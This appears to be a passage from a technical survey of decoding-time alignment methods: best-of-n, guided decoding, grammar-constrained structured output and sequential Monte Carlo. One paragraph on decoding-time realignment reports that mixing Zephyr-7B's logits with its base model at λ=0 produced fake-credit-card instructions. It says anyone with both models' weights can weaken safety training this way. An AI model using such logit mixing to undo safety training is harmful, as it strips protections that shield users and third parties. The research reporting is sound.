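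BOND can also approximate best-of-n for a large n without drawing n samples per prompt. The best of two answers, each of which is already the best of two, is the best of four. Sessa and colleagues therefore train the policy towards the best-of-2 version of a recent copy of itself, update the copy and repeat. If every round were exact, n would double each time, and 16 rounds would give the best of 65,536, about 10 nats from the original model. However, repeated rounds can also move the policy so far that the reward model is no longer reliable.

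## Steering token by token with a predictor of the finished text

Best-of-n sampling generates n complete texts and keeps only the one that scores highest. Guided decoding instead adjusts the base model's probabilities at each token, using a prediction of how the finished text will score. With a perfect prediction, it would sample exactly from the target distribution of KL-regularised training without changing the model's weights.

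### The exact next-token rule

For an unfinished text s, the lookahead function V(s) is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the finished texts x that the base model would write if it continued from s. For a finished text, V is exp(r(x)/β), and for an empty text it is the partition function Z. V, or close variants of it, are also called the value function, twist or prefix scorer.

To find the target's probability that a text begins with s, add up π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z over every text x that begins with s. Each π0(x) is π0(s) times the probability of the rest, so the sum is π0(s)·V(s)/Z. The probability that token y comes next is the probability of beginning with s and then y, divided by the probability of beginning with s. Z cancels, which leaves

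π*(y | s) = π0(y | s) · V(sy) / V(s)

These probabilities sum to one because V(s) is the average of V(sy) over the base model's next tokens. When we multiply them over a whole text, each V in a numerator cancels the same V in the next denominator, leaving the posterior, π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z.

For the editor in the weather example, V("rain") is 0.5 and V("rain today") is 0.8. The rule therefore gives "today" a probability of 0.5 · 0.8/0.5 = 0.8 after "rain", which matches the earlier sum over all four bulletins.

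For a yes-or-no rule, V(s) is the probability that the base model obeys the rule if it continues from s, and the target is the filtered model. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. A valid ending follows A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.9. Before the first token, V is 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.099, so the correct probabilities are

A: 0.9 · 0.01 / 0.099 ≈ 0.09

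B: 0.1 · 0.9 / 0.099 ≈ 0.91

A procedure that only blocked tokens with no valid ending would leave A at 0.9.

The only hard part is estimating V, whose exact value is a sum over every possible completion. Sampling completions is slow because it takes about 100 of them to find one valid ending after A, and the decoder needs an estimate for each candidate token at each position. Small errors in V can also change the token probabilities a lot, because the rule depends on ratios. If an estimator puts V(A) at 0.05 instead of 0.01, the probability of A rises from 0.09 to 0.33.

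### A classifier for unfinished texts

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to estimate V for yes-or-no attributes such as formality. They labelled finished texts and taught the classifier to predict each text's label from every prefix of it. During generation, the decoder multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's output and rescales the results. To save time, it considers only the 200 most probable tokens. The method requires the base model's output probabilities but not its weights.

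Several related methods date from the same period. PPLM (2019) uses gradients to change the base model's internal activations as it writes. GeDi (2020) reweights tokens using smaller language models trained to write text with or without the attribute. DExperts (2021) combines the base model with an "expert" trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text. Yang and Klein contrast their classifier, which predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute, with earlier methods that, like PPLM, consider only whether the next token has it. Their classifier can therefore favour "mysterious ship" in a text about space before any word on the topic list appears, because such a word is likely to follow.

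In one test, the model had to complete Shakespeare's closing couplets from their first lines. The second line had to follow the metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. The method used a separate predictor for each requirement and multiplied the three predictions as if the requirements were independent. The predictors were trained on 10 million texts from GPT-2 Medium, which contained almost no correct couplets. The method succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for both PPLM and the base model. In a separate test of topic control, human raters judged 74% of its texts to be on topic, against 45% for PPLM. It generated all 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

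More than half of the couplets still broke a rule. Yang and Klein acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee an attribute, because the classifier makes errors and the decoder considers only 200 tokens at each step. The classifier also estimates V correctly only if its training texts come from the base model. In a translation test, they trained it on text from another source, and steering raised a formality score only from 0.45 to 0.51. Rewriting the finished translations with a second model raised the score to 0.96 but lost much of the meaning. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell from 17.0 to 7.9 with rewriting, but rose to 18.0 with steering.

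### Controlled Decoding, by token and by block

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extended this approach to rewards of any size. Their prefix scorer U(s) estimates the average reward of the base model's completions, and their token-wise rule makes the probability of y proportional to

π0(y | s) · exp(U(sy)/β)

They prove that this rule is optimal for an objective that considers one token at a time and assumes the base model will write the rest unaided. The exact rule for sampling from the posterior differs because it averages the exponentiated rewards instead of exponentiating the average reward. Suppose the base model is equally likely to choose two openings, C and D. Its texts that begin with C always earn a reward of 0.5, while those that begin with D earn 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the exact rule gives D a probability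 of 0.94, because steering the later tokens will usually lead to a reward of 1. The token-wise rule gives D a probability of 0.02.

One way to train the scorer, following FUDGE, is to have it predict the final reward from each prefix of a text written by the base model. The other, CD-Q, uses the fact that the expected reward after a prefix s equals the expected reward after sy, averaged over the base model's choices of next token y. CD-Q trains the scorer to satisfy this equation, so the scorer can also learn from texts that the base model did not write.

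The block-wise form of Controlled Decoding draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. If a block covers the whole text, this is best-of-n. With shorter blocks, each choice can make the selected block up to K times as probable, and these factors multiply. Three rounds with K = 6 can make a text up to 216 times as probable, and best-of-n would need 216 complete texts to match that. The user also sees the first words after M tokens instead of waiting for complete candidates.

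In a test that rewarded longer replies, block-wise CD-Q with K = 6 achieved about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. The method was less successful at making dialogue more helpful and harmless, where the token-wise form barely improved on trained models and the block-wise form beat PPO and IPO but not best-of-n. The scorers were probably too inaccurate. Even on finished replies, they matched human preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Longer blocks gave better results, which would be expected if the scorer is more reliable on longer passages.

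Because the scorer is separate from the base model, Mudgal and colleagues could reuse it with other models. It worked with larger PaLM 2 models without retraining. When they applied it to a model already trained with DPO, K = 8 gave about the same trade-off as K = 32 did with the original base model.

### Trained models as lookahead functions

Taking the logarithm of the exact rule gives

β · log( π*(y | s)/π0(y | s) ) = β · log V(sy) − β · log V(s)

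The left-hand side depends only on the next-token probabilities of the trained and base models. If training has reached the posterior, we can therefore compute how much each token changes log V without a separate scorer.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derived this result for DPO in *From r to Q* (2024). The DPO loss scores only whole replies, but a distribution over whole replies fixes every next-token probability, so training also assigns credit to individual tokens. They illustrated this with a summary of a post about a job interview. When they changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management, the altered words stood out in the log ratios. This is only one example, and they call for larger studies.

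Several decoders use a separate value function to search for continuations that have a high reward and are probable under the base model. The equation also implies that, when the trained model equals the posterior, this is the same as searching for the continuation most probable under the trained model. Beam search does this approximately by keeping several of the most probable beginnings at each step. On Reddit summaries, keeping five beginnings raised the win rates of DPO-trained models by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as over-optimisation of the implicit reward.

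Proxy tuning uses the same ratio to steer a different model. It multiplies a large base model's next-token probabilities by the ratio of a small tuned model's probabilities to those of its untuned version. This ratio estimates V from the small model's completions, so it is accurate only if the large model would continue the text similarly.

### Changing β after training

Decoding-time realignment, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, introduced, uses a tuned model and its base model to imitate training at a different β. Raising exp(r(x)/β) to the power λ gives exp(λ·r(x)/β), the factor for a penalty weight of β/λ. The ratio of the tuned model to the base model equals the original factor up to a constant, so the new target is proportional to

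π0(x) · ( π*(x)/π0(x) )^λ

For the four replies, λ = 2 should turn the posterior at β = 1 into the one at β = 0.5. Reply D has a weight of 0.293²/0.05 ≈ 1.72, and the four weights sum to about 2.64, so its probability is 0.65, as in the earlier table. λ = 0 gives the base model, λ = 1 gives the tuned model, and values above 1 imitate a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

The formula is exact for whole texts if the tuned model has reached its target, but nobody can rescale the weights of all possible texts. Liu and colleagues therefore apply it separately to each next token. This is the same as mixing the two models' logits before the softmax:

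λ · (tuned model's logits) + (1 − λ) · (base model's logits)

Mixing logits is only an approximation because the target at β/λ depends on the average of exp(λ·r(x)/β) over completions, whereas mixing uses the average of exp(r(x)/β), raised to the power λ. For a given token, the two agree only if every completion after it has the same reward. Suppose two openings are equally likely. After the first, exp(r(x)/β) is always 2. After the second, it is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Both averages are 2, so the tuned model gives each opening probability 0.5, as does mixing the logits with any λ. The exact target gives the second opening probability 0.49 at λ = 0.5, 0.56 at λ = 2 and 0.97 at λ = 10. The approximation is therefore good for small changes but can fail badly when λ is large.

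In the main experiment, they trained a T5-Large model to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1, then imitated training at values from 0.2 down to 0.01. The win rates generally agreed with those of models retrained at each β, and both sets showed that a weaker penalty would have worked better. A second measure was how often a model gives a higher average log-probability per token to the summary people prefer. On this measure, the gap between realigned and retrained models widened as λ rose above 1.

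With the same method, the chat model Zephyr-7B was asked how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions at λ = 0, refused at λ = 1 and produced a garbled refusal at λ = 10. Anyone with the weights of both models can therefore weaken the effect of safety training as easily as strengthen it.

Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for decoding. Averaging their weights into one model avoids this but gives worse results. Liu and colleagues suggest using realignment to find a promising β and then retraining only at that value. Based on their tests with Zephyr, they doubled β from 0.1 to 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 on a chat benchmark, against 7.37 for the original, but did better at mathematics.

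### Lookahead by exact summation

When successes are rare, a classifier has few examples to learn from. Another approach is to approximate the base model with a simpler model whose chance of success can be computed exactly, usually a hidden Markov model (HMM). At each step, an HMM is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, which determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. Because its future depends only on the current state, one can work backwards from the end of the text, computing the chance of success from each state as an average of the chances from the states that can follow it. This accounts for exponentially many possible texts in a number of steps proportional to their length.

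*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a system called Ctrl-G. Ctrl-G trains an HMM on samples from the base model and expresses the rule as a deterministic finite automaton, which reads one token at a time and moves between a finite number of states. For the rule that a text must contain "gets cold", three states are enough: no part of the phrase yet, "gets" just read, and phrase found. The backward calculation gives the chance of success for every pair of HMM state and automaton state. The decoder then multiplies each token's probability under the base model by the HMM's estimate of the probability that the finished text will obey the rule.

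This estimate is exactly zero if no completion can obey the rule, so every output obeys it as long as some text within the maximum length can. Errors in the HMM only change how the decoder divides probability among valid texts. In the two-branch example, if the HMM's estimate of V(A) were 0.05, every output would still be valid, but a third of them, instead of an eleventh, would begin with A.

On CommonGen, a test in which each sentence must use three to five given concepts, Ctrl-G with GPT-2 Large included all the concepts every time, compared with 47% of the time for FUDGE. Zhang and colleagues then tried Ctrl-G with TULU2-7B on story editing, where the text had to include certain phrases, be a certain length, or both. It met every constraint, while GPT-4, now an old model, did so in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions into existing text. Human raters who did not know the constraints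 scored the writing on a five-point scale. They rated GPT-4 higher on continuations (4.40 against 4.08) and Ctrl-G higher on insertions (3.67 against 3.44).

The HMM for TULU2 had 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters, so it added more than a quarter to the size of the 7-billion-parameter base model. A new rule needs a new automaton but no further training. The added time for n tokens is proportional to n·m·h², where h is the number of hidden states and m is the number of transitions in the automaton, so complicated rules add a lot of time.

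*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in plans for household robots. A plan must be in the right format and also make physical sense. For example, the robot must open a dishwasher before putting plates in it. For a typical task, a single automaton for both requirements would have 350 million states and need 107 terabytes of memory. Meta-Ctrl checks the format token by token and the logic action by action, which reduces the memory to under 2 gigabytes. On one set of simulated household tasks, this raised the success rate of Llama 3 8B from 21.3% to 90.4%. On a harder set, 89% of its plans could be executed but only 34% achieved the goal. The automaton tracks progress towards the goal as well as the physical preconditions, so part of the improvement comes from knowledge that people built into the rules.

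An HMM can also provide lookahead for attributes that have no exact definition, such as toxicity. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses a classifier that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights. This product is simple enough for the HMM to compute its exact average over all completions. Weng et al. train the classifier on the logarithm of the score to reduce errors in the small probabilities that matter most for ratios. Adapting the system to 76 characters with different ways of speaking took about three seconds per character. However, because the classifier weights each token separately, it cannot detect an insult made of harmless words.

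HMMs also retain little information about the preceding text. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which changing "they fired the coach after just one" to "they fired the employee after just one" hardly altered the HMM's predictions, although "season" should become much less likely. An HMM retains information only through its hidden state, which can carry at most ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats if there are 4,096 states. The paper's method, Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), predicts the hidden state from the base model's internal representation of the text and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. The 8.3-nat limit still applies, but LTLA uses that capacity better.

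The same kind of lookahead can help with training. The method in *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) trains an HMM once and uses it during reinforcement learning to guide the policy towards reasoning that contains chosen patterns. This could produce examples that the policy would rarely generate on its own.

### Guided decoding and trained models on the same task

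Yidou-Weng and colleagues compare many of these methods on one task, continuing web text with GPT-2 Large without producing toxic language. In the table, "highest toxicity" is the score of the most toxic continuation for each prompt, averaged over prompts, and "toxic" is the estimated probability of producing toxic text. "Distinct pairs" measures variety in wording. "Perplexity" measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model, so lower values usually mean more fluent text. "Time" is per token, relative to the base model.

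| Method | Highest toxicity | Toxic | Distinct pairs | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.385 | 0.254 | 0.87 | 25.6 | 1 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 0.86 | 32.6 | 40 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 0.84 | 60.0 | 2–3 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 0.84 | 32.4 | 2–3 |
| FUDGE | 0.302 | 0.371 | 0.78 | 13.0 | – |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0.80 | 14.3 | 1 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 0.76 | 21.6 | 1 |
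| TRACE | 0.163 | 0.016 | 0.85 | 29.8 | 1.1 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 0.85 | 29.8 | 1.14 |

The two HMM methods produced the least toxic text and kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but they took 10–14% more time per token. PPO and DPO came close on toxicity and added no time, but their text was less varied. A stronger KL penalty might have made their text more varied but also more toxic. The older guided methods were slower and less effective than training.

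Small differences in the table mean little. PPLM appears more toxic than the untouched base model, and FUDGE has a lower maximum toxicity than the base model but a higher probability of toxic text. This suggests the figures come from different experimental set-ups. The better context in LTLA made almost no difference to toxicity, perhaps because most toxicity is apparent from individual words. The HMM methods may have a smaller advantage on attributes such as accuracy, which depend on how the words fit together.

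## Grammar-constrained decoding and structured output

A program that calls a language model usually needs the output in a fixed format such as JSON, a notation for named values and lists. One missing bracket can stop the program from reading it. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents such errors by giving probability zero, at each step, to every token that would make a valid output impossible. Checking only whether a valid ending exists takes much less computation than estimating how likely one is, as the decoders in the previous section do, but it distorts the distribution of outputs.

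### From a schema to a token mask

A developer describes the format in a JSON schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each one takes. The decoding software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. For a regular expression (a simple text pattern) or a schema with limited nesting, a finite automaton like the ones in Ctrl-G is enough. Software for context-free grammars, which allow unlimited nesting, keeps the open elements on a stack, because an automaton's fixed number of states cannot track arbitrarily many of them. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) illustrates such nesting with a web page in which every element can contain further elements.

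At each step, the decoder computes the base model's logits and uses the grammar to find the tokens that can still lead to valid text. It sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a probability of exactly zero and rescales the rest. The record of which tokens to keep is called a mask.

One of OpenAI's schemas requires an object with a single field, "value", that holds a number. The table shows the decoder writing such an object without spaces. The probabilities are invented.

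| Text so far | Base model | After the mask | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` 0.6, `{"` 0.3, `{` 0.1 | `{"` 0.75, `{` 0.25 | `{"` |
| `{"` | `result` 0.5, `val` 0.4, `value` 0.1 | `val` 0.8, `value` 0.2 | `val` |
| `{"val` | `ue":` 0.6, `ue` 0.2, `id` 0.2 | `ue":` 0.75, `ue` 0.25 | `ue":` |
| `{"value":` | `"7` 0.5, `7}` 0.3, `7` 0.2 | `7}` 0.6, `7` 0.4 | `7}` |

After `7}`, the mask allows only the end-of-text token. In the last row, it removes `"7` because a quotation mark would start a string, and the schema requires a number.

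The grammar has five symbols: the opening brace, the key with its quotation marks, the colon, the number and the closing brace. None of the four chosen tokens matches a symbol exactly. The token `{"` contains the brace and the start of the key, and `ue":` completes the key and adds the colon. The software therefore uses a lexer to group characters into symbols and a parser to check the order of the symbols. After `{"val`, the parser has received only the brace, while the lexer has matched part of the key. To test `ue":`, the software feeds the token's characters to the lexer, which passes the finished key and the colon to the parser.

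Testing the whole vocabulary this way at every step is slow. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, report that existing tools could take more than a second per token, or more than 30 minutes to prepare a grammar. Their tool works out beforehand which sequences of grammar symbols the model's tokens can produce from each lexer state. They report that this makes preparation 17.71 times faster without slowing generation. They also found that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the software.

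### Training with and without a mask

Open-source tools, such as jsonformer and the grammars in llama.cpp that Willison mentions in a note titled *OpenAI*, offered masking before the large commercial services did. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that OpenAI's service did not provide access to the full next-token distribution, so outsiders could not add a mask to its models.

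In August 2024, OpenAI added schema masks to its service. It had also trained a new model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to follow complicated schemas. On OpenAI's test of such schemas, the new model's outputs matched the schema 93% of the time with training alone and 100% with the mask added. An older model, gpt-4-0613, scored below 40%.

A 93% success rate is too low for a program that makes many calls. If failures are independent, twenty calls all succeed only 23% of the time. The 100% score is expected, because a correct mask guarantees that every output that finishes matches the schema. The test measured only whether outputs matched the schema, not whether their values were correct.

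### What providers guarantee in 2026

The current developer guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all titled *Structured outputs*, each list a different subset of the JSON Schema standard.

| Provider | Limits on numbers | Limits on list length | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | no, but a field can allow an empty value (null) |
| Anthropic | no | only a minimum of 0 or 1 | up to 24 per request |
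| Google | yes | yes | yes |

OpenAI accepts schemas that refer to themselves, such as the web page example, but Anthropic rejects them. Google may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. OpenAI, Anthropic and dottxt return an error if a schema uses an unsupported feature. dottxt supports most of the standard, according to its *Supported JSON Schema Features*. By contrast, Databricks' services do not enforce length or size limits on lists and objects, according to its *Structured outputs*, so a developer who overlooks this could rely on a limit that has no effect.

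Outputs can be invalid even with a supported schema. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow the model to refuse an unsafe request in ordinary words, and they flag the refusal in the response. Without this exception, the mask would block a refusal such as "I'm sorry" at its first token and force the model to fill in the object.

Outputs can also reach the length limit before they are complete. A mask ensures that the text so far can be finished, but not that the model will finish it in time. OpenAI's older JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular schema, can fail this way. If the prompt does not ask for JSON, the model may write spaces and line breaks until it reaches the limit, since JSON allows them between symbols. Ctrl-G avoids this problem because its calculation includes the maximum length.

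Anthropic describes a less visible exception, in which a schema lists the permitted values of a field but the output may capitalise them differently, such as "Conversation Topic 3" for "Conversation topic 3". The response gives no sign of the mismatch, so a program should ignore case when it compares values.

The first request with a new schema is slow because the service has to compile the grammar. In 2024, OpenAI reported that this usually took less than 10 seconds but sometimes up to a minute. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, reports up to about 90 seconds. Anthropic stops compilation after 180 seconds and keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. Developers who run open models can use masking engines such as XGrammar and Outlines. According to *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the serving program SGLang supports both engines and vLLM supports XGrammar.

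### How masking distorts the distribution

Masking generally does not sample from the filtered model. In the previous section's two-branch example, it leaves the probability of A at 0.9 instead of lowering it to about 0.09, because a valid ending exists after A, even though the base model rarely produces one.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, observed a similar failure in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When they applied a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings beginning with 1, the share of outputs ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and once it had written 0, the mask forced it to complete 00000. If every digit were equally likely to be 0 or 1, the filtered model would give each of the 17 valid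 strings a probability of 1/17, whereas masking would give 00000 a probability of 1/2.

In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove that masking gives the correct next-token probabilities only when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid text. They measured the distortion in Qwen3-8B by total variation distance, which is at most 1. The distance was between 0.17 and 0.68 for small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts, and 0.996 for balanced brackets. Speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to check, reproduces the masked distribution and so does not correct the error.

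The distortion is small if the base model usually follows the grammar. Let v be the probability that the base model generates a valid text. Masking divides each allowed token's probability by the total for all allowed tokens, which is at most 1, so every valid text is at least as probable as under the base model. The filtered model divides the base probability of each valid text by v. The masked probability of a valid text is therefore at least v times its filtered probability, and the total variation distance between the masked and filtered distributions is at most 1 − v.

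In the two-branch example, v is 0.099 and the limit is 0.90, while the distance at the first token is 0.81. For a model that follows its schemas 93% of the time, the average distance is at most 0.07. Training a model to follow schemas therefore also reduces the distortion, so it remains useful even when a mask removes every error.

Without a mask, Qwen3-8B wrote balanced brackets only about once in ten million attempts, so the limit allowed almost any distortion. At such low rates, the filtered model may be a poor target because it depends on the relative probabilities of texts that the model almost never writes. A better prompt might therefore help more than correcting the distortion exactly.

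### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues call sampling from the filtered model, rather than the masked distribution, grammar-aligned decoding. Their algorithm, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), applies the exact rule from the previous section and estimates V, the chance of a valid ending, from its own samples.

ASAp initially sets its estimate of V to 1 for every allowed token, which gives the same result as masking. After generating a text, it works backwards through the tokens and adds up the probability that the mask removed. It then lowers its estimates of V by that amount and uses them to generate the next text.

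In the two-branch example, suppose that each ending is a single token. The first text probably starts with A. ASAp then finds that 99% of the probability after A went to forbidden tokens, and lowers its estimate of V(A) from 1 to 0.01. On the next attempt, the probability of A is

0.9 · 0.01 / (0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 1) ≈ 0.083

Once ASAp has also written a text that starts with B, it lowers V(B) to 0.9, and the probability of A reaches its correct value of 0.091. But if the first text starts with B, the probability of A rises from 0.9 to 0.909, further from the correct value. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true V and never fall below it, but the distribution of outputs can get worse before they converge.

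Convergence can also be slow, because each sample corrects only the estimates along its own path. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) likens ASAp to sampling without replacement, which works well if a few errors account for most of the invalid probability and badly if there are many different errors. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tested ASAp on writing test files for the database program SQLite. Without constraints, only 2 of 500 files from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were valid. After 100 samples, ASAp's outputs were further from the filtered model in KL divergence than those of plain masking. Their method instead corrects masked samples with a Markov chain, one of the Monte Carlo methods covered in the next section.

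There is probably no fast exact method that works for every grammar. Nie and colleagues prove that computing V exactly for a general context-free grammar is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems, even if the model draws each token independently from the same distribution. They also tested a fast approximation that looks one token ahead. On bracket strings, it reduced the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.359. Exact calculation, which is feasible for such simple languages, reduced it to 0.014. On some JSON schemas, the approximation made the distortion worse.

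Özgü and colleagues instead train a small predictor of V, much as FUDGE does, but give it the state of the parser and lexer rather than the text. Both states matter because a token can end partway through a symbol. In one of their grammars, the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor all begin with "bv". After those two letters, the lexer has narrowed the options to these three, but the parser's state has not changed.

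The predictor learns from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, each labelled valid or invalid. Its average KL divergence from the target, across grammars for logical formulas and database queries, was four to five times lower than that of masking and about ten times lower than that of ASAp. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. However, the training data limit its use when the base model rarely produces valid outputs. At a success rate of 0.4%, as in the SQLite task, 1,000 outputs would contain about four valid examples.

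### Effects on the quality of answers

A schema can make answers worse by changing the order in which the model writes. If the answer field comes before the reasoning field, the model commits to an answer before writing any reasoning. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, Castillo found that constrained decoding gave worse results than free text with Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model. Google's Python library also failed to preserve field order, which could break step-by-step reasoning. Google later announced better adherence to the schema's field order in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*.

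Developers can often avoid this problem through schema design. OpenAI suggests a separate field for reasoning steps, and its example places this field before the final answer. Anthropic's models output required fields first, so an optional explanation would follow a required answer even if the schema listed the explanation first. Anthropic applies the grammar only to the final response and leaves the model's preceding reasoning unconstrained. It also warns that a field requesting step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. Databricks advises against heavily nested schemas because they lower output quality.

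Constraints can also improve answers when they contain information that the model lacks. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing JavaScript code that sends requests to web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Each service's official specification was automatically converted into regular expressions, and constraining the output with them eliminated illegal addresses, request methods and arguments. On 395 synthetic tasks, the number of correct requests rose by an average of 209% in one version of the test and 143% in the other. These gains are relative, and the models got most requests wrong without constraints, so many of the constrained requests may still have been wrong.

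Adding relevant documentation to the prompt raised correctness by 113% when the model wrote the whole request, but lowered it by 3% when the address and method were already given, because the model added unnecessary arguments. Combining documentation with constraints raised correctness by an average of 332% in the first setting and 111% in the second, although several models did worse with both than with neither.

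A grammar can rule out syntax errors in program code, but many other errors appear only when the program runs. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) combines grammar checks with style rules and tests that execute the code. It searches a tree of partial programs and can return to an earlier point if a later check fails. It improved the accuracy of small open models on Python, SQL and Rust.

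Correcting the distortion is most useful when an application needs many varied outputs. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used language models to write starting inputs for fuzzing, in which a program searches for bugs by running software on many different inputs. With inputs from their corrected sampler, the fuzzer ran more of the software's code than with inputs from plain masking or ASAp. The distortion matters less for a service that needs only one correct object per request, if the model already follows the schema most of the time.

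### Valid outputs with false or harmful content

A schema restricts the form of an output but does little to ensure that its content is true. OpenAI warns that a valid object can contain mistakes, such as a wrong step in solving an equation, and that the model may invent values if the input is unrelated to the schema. For example, if a schema requires a date and the document contains none, the mask prevents the model from writing "unknown". If the schema allows a null value, the model can leave the field empty, though it may still invent a date.

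Output that satisfies the grammar can still be harmful, because an unrestricted text field accepts insults and dangerous instructions. A grammar can enforce only rules that people can express in terms of symbols. For a bank transfer, it can restrict the currency to three codes, and some services can also cap the amount. The grammar cannot check that the account number belongs to the person the customer meant to pay.

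## Monte Carlo decoding: sampling from the target without retraining

A mask or an imperfect lookahead function gives some texts the wrong probability. Monte Carlo decoding corrects these errors by generating many texts and comparing them. Sequential Monte Carlo generates the texts in parallel, copying some and dropping others as they grow, while Markov chain methods repeatedly revise one complete text. Neither retrains the model, and both approach the exact target distribution with more computation.

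### How sequential Monte Carlo works

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) maintains a fixed number of unfinished texts, called particles, each with a weight that starts at 1. In every round, it extends each particle by a token drawn from a proposal distribution, which can be the base model, the base model with a mask, or a guided decoder. It then multiplies each particle's weight by a factor that corrects for the difference between the proposal and the target. Finally, it resamples by drawing a new set of particles from the old one with probabilities proportional to the weights, then makes the weights equal again. This usually produces several copies of each high-weight particle and usually removes those with low weights.

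When a mask is the proposal, the correction factor is the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed tokens. This factor reverses the mask's rescaling.

In the two-branch example, the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and a valid ending follows A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.9. Of ten particles, nine would typically start with A and one with B. The mask allows both first tokens, so all weights stay at 1. At the second token, the mask forces a valid ending, and each A particle's weight falls to 0.01 while the B particle's falls to 0.9. The nine A particles have a total weight of 0.09, so each resampling draw picks A with probability 0.09/0.99 ≈ 0.09. This matches the probability of A under the filtered model, whereas the mask alone would leave it at 0.9.

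The correction comes only after the second token, when the weights show that A was a poor start. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a form of hindsight. In one of its examples, a model must continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. Masking produces "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and gets stuck, because "mortg" is within the limit but "mortgage" is not. With SMC, the weight of such a particle collapses at the next token, and resampling replaces the particle with a copy of a more promising one.

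### What more particles guarantee

The number of particles that start with B varies from run to run. With ten particles, there is a 35% chance that none starts with B, and then every output starts with A. Averaged over runs, the probability that an output starts with A is 0.90 with one particle, 0.39 with ten and 0.10 with a hundred, compared with an exact value of 0.091.

Under mild assumptions, the distribution of outputs approaches the target as the number of particles grows. SMC also gives an estimate of Z that is correct on average for any number of particles. In the example, this estimate is the average weight before resampling, and its expected value is 0.099, the exact value of Z.

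No such guarantee holds for the outputs of a small set. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, note that the number of samples needed when weighting complete texts grows exponentially with KL(target‖proposal). The divergence in the example is 1.8 nats, which suggests about six samples, but 10 nats would suggest about 22,000. Resampling during generation can reduce the number, because each round only has to correct the error from the latest tokens.

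### Programs, learned twists and slow checks

Lew and colleagues built LLaMPPL, a programming library that runs sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) on short programs specifying how to extend a text and what conditions it must meet. Their examples include filling blanks in a sentence and writing a text that is probable under two prompts at once. For the two-prompt task, drawing tokens from a distribution that combined both prompts gave better results than drawing them from one prompt's distribution and weighting by the other's, although both methods had the same target.

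They also contrast sampling with beam search, which looks for the most probable text. A wide beam search for the most probable continuation of "The Fed says" returned only "no". That continuation is very improbable, but each long continuation is even less probable, because the total probability of long continuations is split among so many of them.

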